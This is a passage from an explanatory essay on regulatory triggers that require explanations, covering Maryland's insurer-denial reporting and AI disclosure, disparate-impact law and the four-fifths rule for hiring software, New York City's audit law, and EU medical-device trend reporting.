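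Many of the explanations that carriers file will therefore concern a handful of cases, and often the carrier will have no particular cause to report. Saying so takes little effort if one sentence is enough. But a regulator with no extra staff has to find the important explanations among the trivial ones, and a minimum count like the one suggested earlier would remove most of the trivial ones.

Large categories have the opposite problem. BlueChoice issued 19,170 pharmacy denials in 2024 and could issue up to 1,916 more the next year without reaching a 10% increase. That increase would exceed the state's total mental health denials. The pharmacy category is also broad. If one drug accounted for 5% of a carrier's pharmacy denials and those denials doubled, the category would grow by only 5%.

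Carriers report the counts themselves, and they don't all seem to count the same thing. Two Aetna companies reported no denials for laboratory and radiology services in 2024 but 103 appeals about those services. One of the two, Aetna Health, reported 178 denials and 246 appeals across all services. Some appeals may concern denials from the previous year, or the companies may leave out denials that a contractor issued. A carrier that reports no denials for a service cannot set off the trigger for it. If a carrier's denials rise from zero, the percentage growth cannot be calculated, and the law does not say how to treat that case.

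### Membership and slow growth

A trigger that uses counts also responds to changes in membership, which can be rapid. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, enrolment rose by 6.8% at Optimum Choice and by 45% at Delta Dental of Pennsylvania. A carrier that grew like that would soon have to explain an increase in its count, which it could easily attribute to its new members.

Shrinking membership can hide stricter decisions, and it is the more worrying case in Maryland. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2025) told legislators that denials in the fully insured market had more than doubled since 2015 while the market shrank, rising from 4.6% of covered lives to 12.7% in 2023. If the number of denials had exactly doubled over those eight years, it would have grown by about 9% a year, which would meet the three-year test but not the one-year test. Denials relative to covered lives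 rose by about 13.5% a year on average, which would meet both.

A trigger based on denials per member would fix this, but the state could not yet have run one in 2025. Carriers began reporting enrolment and clean claims only in the second half of 2024, so the first comparison of full-year figures will be between 2025 and 2026. The new data also need cleaning. Ameritas, mainly a dental insurer in these figures, reported 105,810 members in one quarter and 11,284 in the next, while its claims barely changed. One of those enrolment numbers is almost certainly a mistake, and a trigger based on denials per member would have registered a ninefold rise.

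The rate also depends on the denominator. Dividing the 2024 denials by the total enrolment carriers reported gives 5.7%, less than half the 12.7% the agency calculated for 2023, probably because total enrolment includes many people with only dental cover.

Slow growth, which can escape both tests, is harder to fix. If a carrier's denials grow at a steady yearly rate $g$, the increase does not trigger the three-year test as long as $(1+g)^3$ is below 1.25, meaning $g$ is below about 7.7%. At 7.5% a year, denials double in about 9.6 years.

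A longer window would catch slower growth, but not all of it. A test for 50% growth over ten years would still miss anything slower than about 4.1% a year. A fixed baseline would eventually catch any steady growth. If denials grew 7.5% a year, they would be 25% above the baseline by the fourth year. The trigger would then fire every year after that. To avoid this, a regulator could raise the baseline, but only after accepting the carrier's explanation for the increase.

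The wording of the three-year test is also open to interpretation. The calculation above compares a year with the one three years earlier. A carrier could instead compare the first of the preceding three years with the last, which covers only two yearly increases. Two increases of just under 10% add up to just under 21%, so on that reading the three-year test could be met only if one of the two years had already met the 10% test. Denials could then grow by 9.9% a year indefinitely, doubling in a little over seven years, without the carrier having to explain the increase.

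The test also works with a delay, because carriers file every quarter but the test uses whole calendar years. If a carrier switches to a new review system in January 2026, the effect will not count as growth in a preceding calendar year until the carrier's 2027 reports. The Commissioner can compare the quarterly counts sooner, but the carrier has no duty to explain them before then.

### What carriers must report about software

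A companion law, House Bill 820, added AI to the same quarterly report. Carriers must now report whether "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool was used" in their adverse decisions (text from Counsel Stack). According to *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, a slide presentation by Kwei, a senior official at the agency, software may not deny, delay or modify care, or replace the health care provider's role in the decision. A physician, or a panel that includes one, must make every denial, a requirement that predates the AI rules. The state had separately adopted the insurance regulators' model bulletin on AI in 2024. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) lists fines, misdemeanour charges and loss of certification among the possible penalties for breaking the 2025 law.

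The law does not link its question about AI to its growth trigger. A carrier whose denials have jumped must describe changes in medical management, which would seem to include a new review tool if it contributed to the rise, but this requirement does not mention software. A carrier could truthfully write that its reviewers now follow the clinical criteria more consistently, and leave out that a new program shows them which criteria a request fails. The Commissioner would have to compare the two parts of the report and ask about the program.

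How much the AI answer reveals will depend on how carriers read the words "used in making". The League of Life and Health Insurers of Maryland, the insurers' state trade group, told legislators that denials "are always made by a human", according to testimony quoted by Alston & Bird. If a carrier concludes that AI is therefore not "used in making" denials, it can answer "no" for every one. UnitedHealthcare's 2021 model would be hard to classify, because clinicians who used it denied more requests but no software issued a denial.

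Carriers also have a reason to prefer the narrow reading, since answering "yes" raises the question of whether software replaced a physician. In a September 2026 letter, the Maryland Hospital Association (2026) asked whether carriers use AI to pick claims for review, apply clinical criteria or recommend decisions. If the form listed those uses separately, carriers would find it much harder to answer with a blanket "no".

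The data are also limited because carriers started answering the AI question only in October 2025, and some had surely brought in software before then. The state will have no record of AI use at those carriers from before the change, so their answers cannot show whether denials rose when they adopted the software. The answers may be more useful for carriers that automate from now on.

### The arguments in 2025

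Pamela Beidle, who sponsored the Senate bill and chairs the Finance Committee, told the committee's members that denials had grown by 38.6% between 2019 and 2023, and pharmacy denials by about 71.6% (Beidle, 2025). Maryland had tightened its rules on denials and appeals the year before, and Beidle argued that such rules help patients only if carriers comply. The trigger would give the agency a way to check whether carriers are complying.

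Consumer advocates in the Attorney General's office mostly agreed. Williams (2025), the deputy director of that office's health advocacy unit, expected the explanations to expose problems in how carriers make decisions. But Williams thought the clause about examinations was unnecessary, because the Commissioner had long been able to examine a carrier whenever it was advisable. If Williams is right, the law's only real addition is the duty to explain.

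Hospitals made the strongest claim about AI. In its February 2025 testimony, the Maryland Hospital Association (2025) said that the value of denied hospital claims had risen from $143 million in 2013 to $477 million in 2024, and that the rise in wrongful denials was "driven in part" by AI. It gave no evidence for the claim about AI. In its September 2026 letter, the association said the state still needed to find out whether AI was contributing to the rise. The later position is better supported. Hospitals also have money at stake, since they often do not get paid when a claim is denied.

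Insurers put no objection to the trigger on record. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025) lists one opponent of the Senate bill, a witness from a local pharmacy who submitted no testimony. The General Assembly lists no opponents of the House version. Perhaps carriers thought a written explanation would be a small burden, or preferred to focus on other bills.

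In testimony, the League's executive director, Celentano (2025), backed a bill to set up a study group on denials but complained of "a lot of misinformation about what actually happens". Celentano objected to the hospital association helping to staff the group, saying the association was clearly biased and that carriers disputed its data. The legislature still kept the association in a consulting role. On House Bill 820, the Maryland General Assembly recorded the League as in favour with amendments and AHIP as opposed. The League opposed another bill that would have required quarterly reports on carriers' use of AI. The sponsor withdrew that bill.

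A year later the League of Life and Health Insurers of Maryland (2026) cited House Bill 820 in opposing a further bill on human review of AI decisions, arguing that existing law already ensured that a person makes the final decision. That is a fair reading of the law, but it doesn't address the concern that software may shape the person's decision. A count of denials can pick up that influence whether or not anyone admits to using AI.

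### The first year of reports

No carrier's explanation under the trigger appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Maryland Insurance Administration's September 2025 bulletin to carriers about its revised reporting form covered the AI question and the zip code data but did not mention explanations of growth. The Commissioner must publish a yearly summary based on the quarterly reports, and the one covering 2025 is due this month. *Workgroup to Study The Rise in Adverse Decisions*, a 2026 presentation by Commissioner Grant, lists AI use among the additions to that summary, but not explanations of growth.

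The agency runs an online dashboard that, according to Kwei, lets anyone look up the number of denials by company, service and year. A journalist or a patients' group could use it to work out which carriers crossed 10% and should have explained why. They could then ask the carriers or the agency for the explanations, which the state does not seem to have published.

The study group was due to report to the legislature on December 1, 2026, a year later than first planned, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Condensed Draft Work Plan* (2026). The law that created the group requires a comparison of adverse decisions with total claims (Maryland General Assembly, 2025), which is closer to a rate than anything in the trigger. The Maryland Hospital Association wants the group to go further, and argues in its *Workgroup to Study the Rise in Adverse Decisions MHA Comment Letter*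 (2026) that agencies should use denial data to find systemic problems and change policy, not just report it. It also wants the data to include denials for administrative reasons and to show why carriers reverse decisions on appeal.

Maryland's legislators have also considered a trigger based on gaps in access to care. A 2026 bill on mental health parity, the principle that insurers should not treat mental health care more strictly than other care, would require carriers to explain differences in access in some circumstances. The Senate Finance Committee had given the bill a favourable report by late March, according to a bill tracker from NABIP (2026), an association of insurance agents and brokers.

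Inpatient rehabilitation currently shares a reporting category with physical, occupational and speech therapy, but will get its own in the 2026 data. That would make a rise like UnitedHealthcare's much easier to see in the plans that Maryland regulates. But the new category will have no earlier data for comparison, so the 10% test cannot apply to it until the 2027 figures are in, and the 25% test cannot apply until the 2029 figures are in.

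## The four-fifths rule in US employment law

Maryland's trigger compares an insurer with its own past, while a much older trigger in US employment law compares groups of people over the same period. If a hiring or promotion practice rejects one racial group, or one sex, much more often than another, the employer may have to justify the practice in court. Such a gap, called a disparate impact, can make a practice illegal even if the employer never meant to discriminate.

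### From Griggs to the 1991 Civil Rights Act

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Before it took effect, Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had confined its Black workers to its lowest-paid department. On the day the law took effect in 1965, the company began to require new hires in any better-paid department to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma. The requirements applied to everyone, but in the 1960 census 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

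In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the requirements broke the law, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The company could not show that either requirement had much to do with doing the jobs, and white employees hired earlier without a diploma were still doing them well. The Court reasoned that Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

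The Court later made such cases harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other staff were white. The Court held that this contrast proved nothing by itself, and that workers had to identify the specific practice behind a gap. It also made workers bear the burden of persuading a judge that the employer's reason was inadequate. Congress moved that burden to employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice, as the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel notes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

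Since 1991, a case has had three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

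The employer's justification is a required explanation, and it must meet a stricter standard than Maryland's. A Maryland insurer can report that it looked for a reason and found none, but an employer that cannot justify its practice loses the case. Employers usually rely on a validation study, which checks, for example, whether people who score higher on a test later do the job better. But nobody monitors employers' rejection rates the way Maryland counts denials. Someone has to suspect a gap and bring a charge, and rejected applicants rarely know how others fared.

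The requirement to identify a specific practice could have seriously hindered people challenging software, because a model may combine hundreds of inputs into one score. But the 1991 Act lets a court treat the whole decision process as one practice if the worker shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. An applicant could then challenge the score without working out which input caused the gap.

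### The four-fifths rule

The 1991 Act does not define how large a gap must be. The usual yardstick comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, adopted in 1978 together with the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission. The Guidelines define a selection rate as the share of applicants whom an employer hires, promotes or otherwise selects. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths, or 80%, of the rate for the most successful group:

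$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most successful group}}$$

Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply for a job, and screening software advances 90 of the men and 42 of the women to an interview. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio is 70%, below the rule's 80% threshold. The software would have needed to advance 48 women to pass. *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, by the testing consultant Dan Biddle, traces the 80% figure to a California advisory panel that chose it in the early 1970s as a compromise between 70% and 90%. In May 2023 the EEOC published guidance that applied the rule to hiring software as a rule of thumb. The agency took the guidance off its website in January 2025.

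Because the rule compares groups' selection rates, not changes in those rates over time, it can give the wrong signal about automation. Suppose human recruiters advanced women at 60% of the men's rate, and the software that replaced them advances women at 75% of the men's rate. The software has narrowed the gap but still fails the rule. If the ratio had instead fallen from 100% to 82%, the software would pass even though women were worse off relative to men than before.

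### Small samples, large samples and rejections

The table applies the rule to five imaginary employers and includes the result of the two-proportion test described earlier, where a z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For rejections, the ratio is the lower rejection rate divided by the higher one.

| Men selected | Women selected | Selection rates | Ratio, selections | Ratio, rejections | z |
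|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 50%, 30% | 60% | 71% | 0.9 |
| 90 of 300 | 42 of 200 | 30%, 21% | 70% | 89% | 2.2 |
| 5,000 of 50,000 | 4,100 of 50,000 | 10%, 8.2% | 82% | 98% | 9.9 |
| 950 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 95%, 90% | 95% | 50% | 4.2 |
| 50 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 | 5%, 3% | 60% | 98% | 2.3 |

The employer with 20 applicants fails, but selecting one more woman would have brought the ratio to exactly 80%, which passes. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. If 50 men and 50 women apply to an employer that treats them identically and selects 30% of applicants on average, there is about a 46% chance that one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's. With 1,000 of each, the chance is about one in a thousand.

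At very large employers, the rule can instead miss a real gap. The employer with 100,000 applicants passes with a ratio of 82%, although chance would almost never produce its z-score of 9.9. If it had selected women at the men's rate, 900 more women would have gone through. Hiring platforms that screen applicants for many companies can reach these numbers quickly, and a fixed ratio lets them leave gaps of this size unexplained.

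The result can also depend on whether one compares selection rates or rejection rates. An employer that selects 95% of men and 90% of women passes the rule, yet it rejects women twice as often as men. An employer that selects 5% of men and 3% of women fails, although its rejection rates of 95% and 97% are nearly the same. Because the Guidelines compare selection rates, the rule is lenient when most applicants are selected and strict when very few are. A regulator that applied the rule to insurance would have to choose between comparing approvals and comparing denials. If an insurer denied 10% of one group's requests and 20% of another's, the approval ratio would be 89% and the insurer would pass, even though it denied the second group's requests twice as often.

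The gap in percentage points, the z value and the odds ratio are the same size whether one counts selections or rejections. The odds ratio compares the odds of selection in the two groups. If 95% of men and 90% of women are selected, the odds are 19 to 1 for men and 9 to 1 for women, an odds ratio of about 2.1. The odds of rejection differ by the same factor.

Under the Guidelines, agencies may disregard a gap that exceeds the four-fifths threshold if it rests on small numbers, and may act on a smaller gap if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The threshold is therefore less certain than the 80% figure suggests.

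### Two or three standard deviations

Courts do not have to follow the four-fifths rule, and many give more weight to a test of whether chance could explain the difference in selection rates. The usual form of that test comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people it summoned for jury service over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Supreme Court said that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

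That phrase is imprecise, because chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard deviations about 5% of the time and one of more than three about 0.3% of the time.

The result also depends on the baseline. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a suburban district near St Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the area's teachers if the city counted as part of the labour market, and 5.7% if it did not. The number of Black teachers hired was more than six standard deviations below the number expected from the larger market, but less than two below the number expected from the smaller one. The Court sent the case back so that a lower court could decide which market to use.

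With enough applicants, even a very small gap is statistically significant under the courts' test, and judges disagree about whether a gap must also be large enough to matter in practice. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about police drug tests on hair samples, about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive over eight years, compared with about 0.3% of white ones. The Black pass rate was therefore about 99% of the white pass rate. A federal appeals court nevertheless found a disparate impact and declined to require practical significance. The case then moved on to whether the city could justify the test. Since a positive result could cost an officer their job, the fourfold difference in failure rates seems to describe the harm better than the nearly equal pass rates.

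### A good overall result and a bad step

Under the Guidelines, agencies generally do not pursue an employer whose overall selection process passes the four-fifths rule, even if one step within it fails. Connecticut tried to use the same reasoning as a defence in court. It had given a written test to state employees who wanted to become welfare supervisors, and 54% of the 48 Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates, a ratio of 68%. The state then promoted 11 of the Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the white candidates (14%), so the overall promotion rate was higher for Black candidates.

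In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected the defence by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that a Black candidate who failed an unjustified test gained nothing when other Black candidates were promoted. Justice Lewis Powell warned in dissent that employers who could not afford to validate their tests might drop them or hire by quota.

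The ruling matters for software that screens applicants early in hiring. Suppose a program advances 20% of men and 12% of women, and recruiters then hire 10% of the men and 17% of the women who reach them. The employer hires about 2% of each group, so a trigger based on the final result would not fire. The women whom the program wrongly rejected would still have lost their chance at the job, and under *Teal* they could challenge the screening step. Testing every step does produce more false alarms, though, because it adds comparisons.

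### The charge that thresholds lead to quotas

In the four-fifths example above, the employer could pass by advancing six more women, chosen because they are women, which would cost much less than validating the software. The main objection to thresholds for gaps between groups is that they encourage employers to select people this way. The Supreme Court raised this objection in *Wards Cove*, and it is central to the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion. The Office argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so the threat of liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits.

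The opinion's leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters who wanted promotion. On the exam for captain, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and the same share of Hispanic candidates. On the exam for lieutenant, 58% of white, 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed. All of these gaps failed the four-fifths rule. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit, and a group of mostly white firefighters who had expected promotion sued.

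The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, again by five votes to four. The majority held that an employer may not discard results because of race unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate-impact case. A failed four-fifths test was not enough, because the exams were job-related and the city had no good evidence of an equally valid alternative. The gap on the captain exam could also have been due to chance, since only 25 white and 8 Black candidates took it and the two-proportion test gives a z of about 1.3. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing only for himself, said that the disparate-impact provisions put "a racial thumb on the scales" and might be unconstitutional.

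Defenders of the law reply that critics confuse a gap with a violation. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact. An employer may keep using a test that measures what the job requires, however large the gap, if no less discriminatory alternative would work as well. Title VII also limits quotas. It does not require employers to prefer any group because of a workforce imbalance, and since 1991 it has barred them from adjusting test scores by race or sex.

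New Haven is at least one clear case of what the critics fear. The Court responded by requiring better evidence before an employer acts on a gap, but it left disparate-impact liability in place. A threshold probably pushes employers toward quotas more strongly when justifying a practice is slow, expensive and unlikely to satisfy anyone.

The constitutional part of the objection is weaker against a trigger like Maryland's, which compares an organisation with its own past, because calculating whether denials rose by 10% doesn't require sorting patients by race. An insurer could still hold down its denial figures by approving a few doubtful requests each December, but that would not involve treating people differently by race or sex.

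### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, applies the impact ratio to hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The summary must include impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

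The law sets no threshold, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 30% and keep using the software without explaining anything to the city. Publication is meant to put pressure on employers or give applicants evidence for a lawsuit under another law. The risk of a lawsuit also gives an employer with a poor ratio a reason not to publish it.

For software that gives candidates a score, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median, the published ratio is 92%. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 75 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 33%. In some circumstances, employers can also rely on an audit of pooled data from several companies, so the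 published figures may not closely reflect their own applicants.

Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's definition covers only software that outweighs the other factors in a decision or can overrule a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualifies. An outsider therefore cannot tell an employer that broke the law from one that had nothing to report, hence the title. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, found that unclear definitions and poor access to data had kept the law from creating an effective system of audits.

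The city agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, did little to close the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of its enforcement. The agency had received only two complaints about hiring software between July 2023 and June 2025, and 75% of the auditors' test calls about such software to the city's 311 helpline never reached the right department. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, since an applicant who receives no notice has no way to know that software was involved.

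Maryland has a similar problem because insurers can interpret its question about AI narrowly. But Maryland counts denials whether or not an insurer reports using software, while New York City has no such count for rejected applicants.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Executive Order 14281). The Justice Department quotes the order as saying that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that relied only on disparate impact, according to the Associated Press.

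The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, in the Office of Legal Counsel opinion that EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had requested. The opinion concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to an employer's likely intent. Under its reading of Title VII, disparate impact is only a way to detect hidden discriminatory intent. Under that reading, courts should presume that selection procedures are job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Workers would also have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.

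This would leave very little of the required explanation. Without any evidence that the people a résumé screener selects do the job better, an employer might be able to justify it by saying that it saves recruiters time, which would be true of almost any automated system.

On July 1, 2026, a group of former EEOC leaders called the EEO Leaders published a rebuttal, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII was never only about motive, because since 1964 it has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They object that the opinion relies on Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*, ignores how the majority resolved the conflict, and offers no evidence that the law pressures employers into race-based decisions. They also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that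 make employers check automated systems. The former officials have the better case on the text of the statute, since Congress wrote the burden on employers into law in 1991 and "business necessity" is hard to read as "convenient". It is less clear whether the current Supreme Court would uphold that burden.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Guidelines. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027 (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review. The agency does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. According to its summary, the withdrawal would not affect how the other agencies apply the Guidelines. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep the records used to calculate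 selection rates. That duty remains for now, and in June 2026 the White House's regulatory office approved extending it until June 2029, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026).

The EEOC has already withdrawn other guidance, voting in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 advice to employers on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

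### The end of the workforce reports

Since 1966 the EEOC has required large private employers, generally those with at least 100 workers, to report each year how many people they employ by race, sex and job category. These EEO-1 reports do not contain selection rates, so they are not enough to apply the four-fifths rule. Investigators used them to decide which employers to investigate, much as a regulator might use denial counts.

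In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the reports. It argued that they may encourage employers to discriminate against people who are not considered minorities, and that collecting racial data from every large employer without any allegation of wrongdoing may be unconstitutional. It also cited the burden on employers, which an earlier estimate put at 5.2 million hours and about $273 million a year. On December 8 the commission voted 2–1 to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Lucas argued that the agency can still subpoena the data when it investigates a company. Kalpana Kotagal, the one Democrat on the commission, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" but would make it harder to prove.

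Subpoenas are a reasonable substitute for routine reporting once someone has complained, but they don't help the EEOC find companies that nobody has complained about, which is the main advantage of routine reporting. Karla Gilbride, the agency's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that the reports had been a quick way to work out which employers to focus on.

### The case before the Supreme Court

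On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a constitutional case about intentional discrimination in admissions to four selective middle schools in Maryland. It is not a Title VII case. According to the Supreme Court's docket (2026), the question is whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy must show that it left their racial group with a smaller share of places than of applicants. The parents who sued have until December 10 to file their main brief, and the school board has until January 19, 2027.

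A comparison between groups can miss a change over time, as a middle school admissions case shows. After a school district began to consider the poverty level of applicants' schools, the share of Asian American students admitted fell, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). The lower courts dismissed the parents' lawsuit because Asian American students were still admitted at a higher rate than their share of applicants would predict. If a group makes up 40% of applicants and its share of places falls from 60% to 45% after a policy change, a comparison with the applicant pool shows no harm despite the large drop from the previous year.

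The parents argue that under the lower courts' approach a government could set racial targets, meet them and avoid any inquiry into its motives. The school board calls the current policy a colourblind lottery. A shift in the group's share would be a fair reason to ask the board for an explanation, but it would not settle the dispute, because the policy could have reduced that share for reasons unrelated to race. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could also affect how disparate impact works in employment.

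### What private suits and state laws preserve

So far, the federal changes concern what agencies enforce. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion does not bind the courts, so workers can still sue under Title VII, and state and local agencies can still sue under their own laws. Husch Blackwell therefore advises employers to keep following the established framework. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) predicts that statistics will remain central to private lawsuits and says that AI makes selection decisions harder to defend, because employers often cannot explain why one applicant scored higher than another. It adds that several states, including California and New Jersey, have passed or proposed requirements to test hiring software for discriminatory results.

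Employers may even be worse off if the Guidelines are rescinded. An employer that validated a test as the Guidelines prescribe could be fairly confident that its justification would hold up. National Law Review points out that rescission would remove this safe harbour without removing the liability, although courts may keep using the same validation principles.

Private lawsuits are a slow substitute for a regulator, but they can reach the companies that make hiring software. Derek Mobley, who says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its tools during the relevant period.

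## Trend reporting for medical devices

Under European law on medical devices, before a manufacturer sells a device, it must write down how often it expects certain harms, and it must later report any significant increase above that level. This baseline doesn't require two groups to compare, as the four-fifths rule does, or figures from earlier years, as Maryland's trigger does.

This duty is part of post-market surveillance, the monitoring of a product for harms after it goes on sale. Trials before sale are too small and too short to find every harm. A complication that affects 1% of patients would fail to appear in a trial of 300 about 5% of the time. Trials also tend to end before an implant has had time to wear out, and the doctors who run them often have more practice with the device than those who use it later.

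The EU's definition of a medical device includes software, so the maker of a program that reads X-rays has the same duty as the maker of a hip implant. The duty falls on the manufacturer (the developer, in the terms used so far), not on the hospital that uses the device (the deployer).

### What Article 88 requires

Article 88 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) sets the trend reporting rule, which has applied since May 2021. It covers incidents that are not serious and side effects that the manufacturer expected. Manufacturers must report most serious incidents individually under a separate article. But if a manufacturer has described a side effect in the product information and stated its frequency in the technical documentation, it doesn't have to report each case, even a serious one. It only has to monitor the rate, so the rate it declared is very important.

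According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, the manufacturer checks whether the increase in frequency or severity is statistically significant, then whether it significantly affects the balance of benefits and risks, and finally whether the benefits still justify the risks. Under the current law, the manufacturer must report only if the increase meets the first two conditions and has led, or may lead, to risks that are unacceptable when weighed against the benefits.

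Article 88 measures the increase against the "foreseeable frequency or severity" of such incidents over a specific period, as stated in the manufacturer's own documents. The manufacturer also chooses the statistical method and observation period, and must record both in its surveillance plan.

National authorities may then assess the report themselves and require the manufacturer to take appropriate measures to protect patients. If they do, they must tell the European Commission, the other national authorities and the notified body (a private organisation that checks riskier devices before sale) that certified the device. Article 88 sets no deadline for a trend report.

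### The guidance and the proposed amendment

The most detailed official advice is *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), a draft from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together the national authorities. It is not legally binding, and the final version may differ, as the consultancy Casus Consulting warns. The MDCG published more general guidance on post-market surveillance in December 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR*).

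Under the draft, a manufacturer should count incidents worldwide, which gives it more data, and file a report if at least one occurred in the European Economic Area, Türkiye or Northern Ireland. The report should state the threshold, the method, the observation period and any action to reduce the risk. The manufacturer should file it only after a preliminary analysis that covers the possible cause. If the explanation later proves wrong, for example because the cause was poor storage and not a faulty part, the manufacturer should correct it in a follow-up report.

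This goes further than Maryland's requirement to explain, because the manufacturer must also act to bring the rate back to an acceptable level. Under the draft, a fall below the threshold is one sign that the action has worked. An authority that is not satisfied can require more.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 88 as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on device makers. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would delete the condition about unacceptable risk, so a manufacturer would have to report any statistically significant increase that could have a significant impact on the benefit-risk analysis. This would broaden the duty and remove an awkward feature of the current text, which requires a report only from a manufacturer that has concluded its own product may be unacceptably risky. The manufacturer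 would still judge whether the impact was significant.

Other parts of the proposal would loosen the rules. Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Makers of higher-risk devices now update their periodic safety reports every year. Under the proposal, they would update them in the first year after certification and then usually every two years.

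In June 2026, EU governments supported the aims of the reform but needed more work to agree on a position (EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*). Health ministers have since agreed on one (Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*). The European Parliament's public health committee has backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). In November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. The current Article 88 stays in force until Parliament and the Council adopt a final text.

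### A declared rate, a count and a test

Suppose a manufacturer declares that an adhesive patch causes a rash in 2 of every 1,000 uses, and chooses an observation period of three months. People use 15,000 patches in one quarter, so the manufacturer expects 30 rashes. It receives reports of 45. A simple test compares the count with the expected number:

$$z = \frac{c - e}{\sqrt{e}}$$

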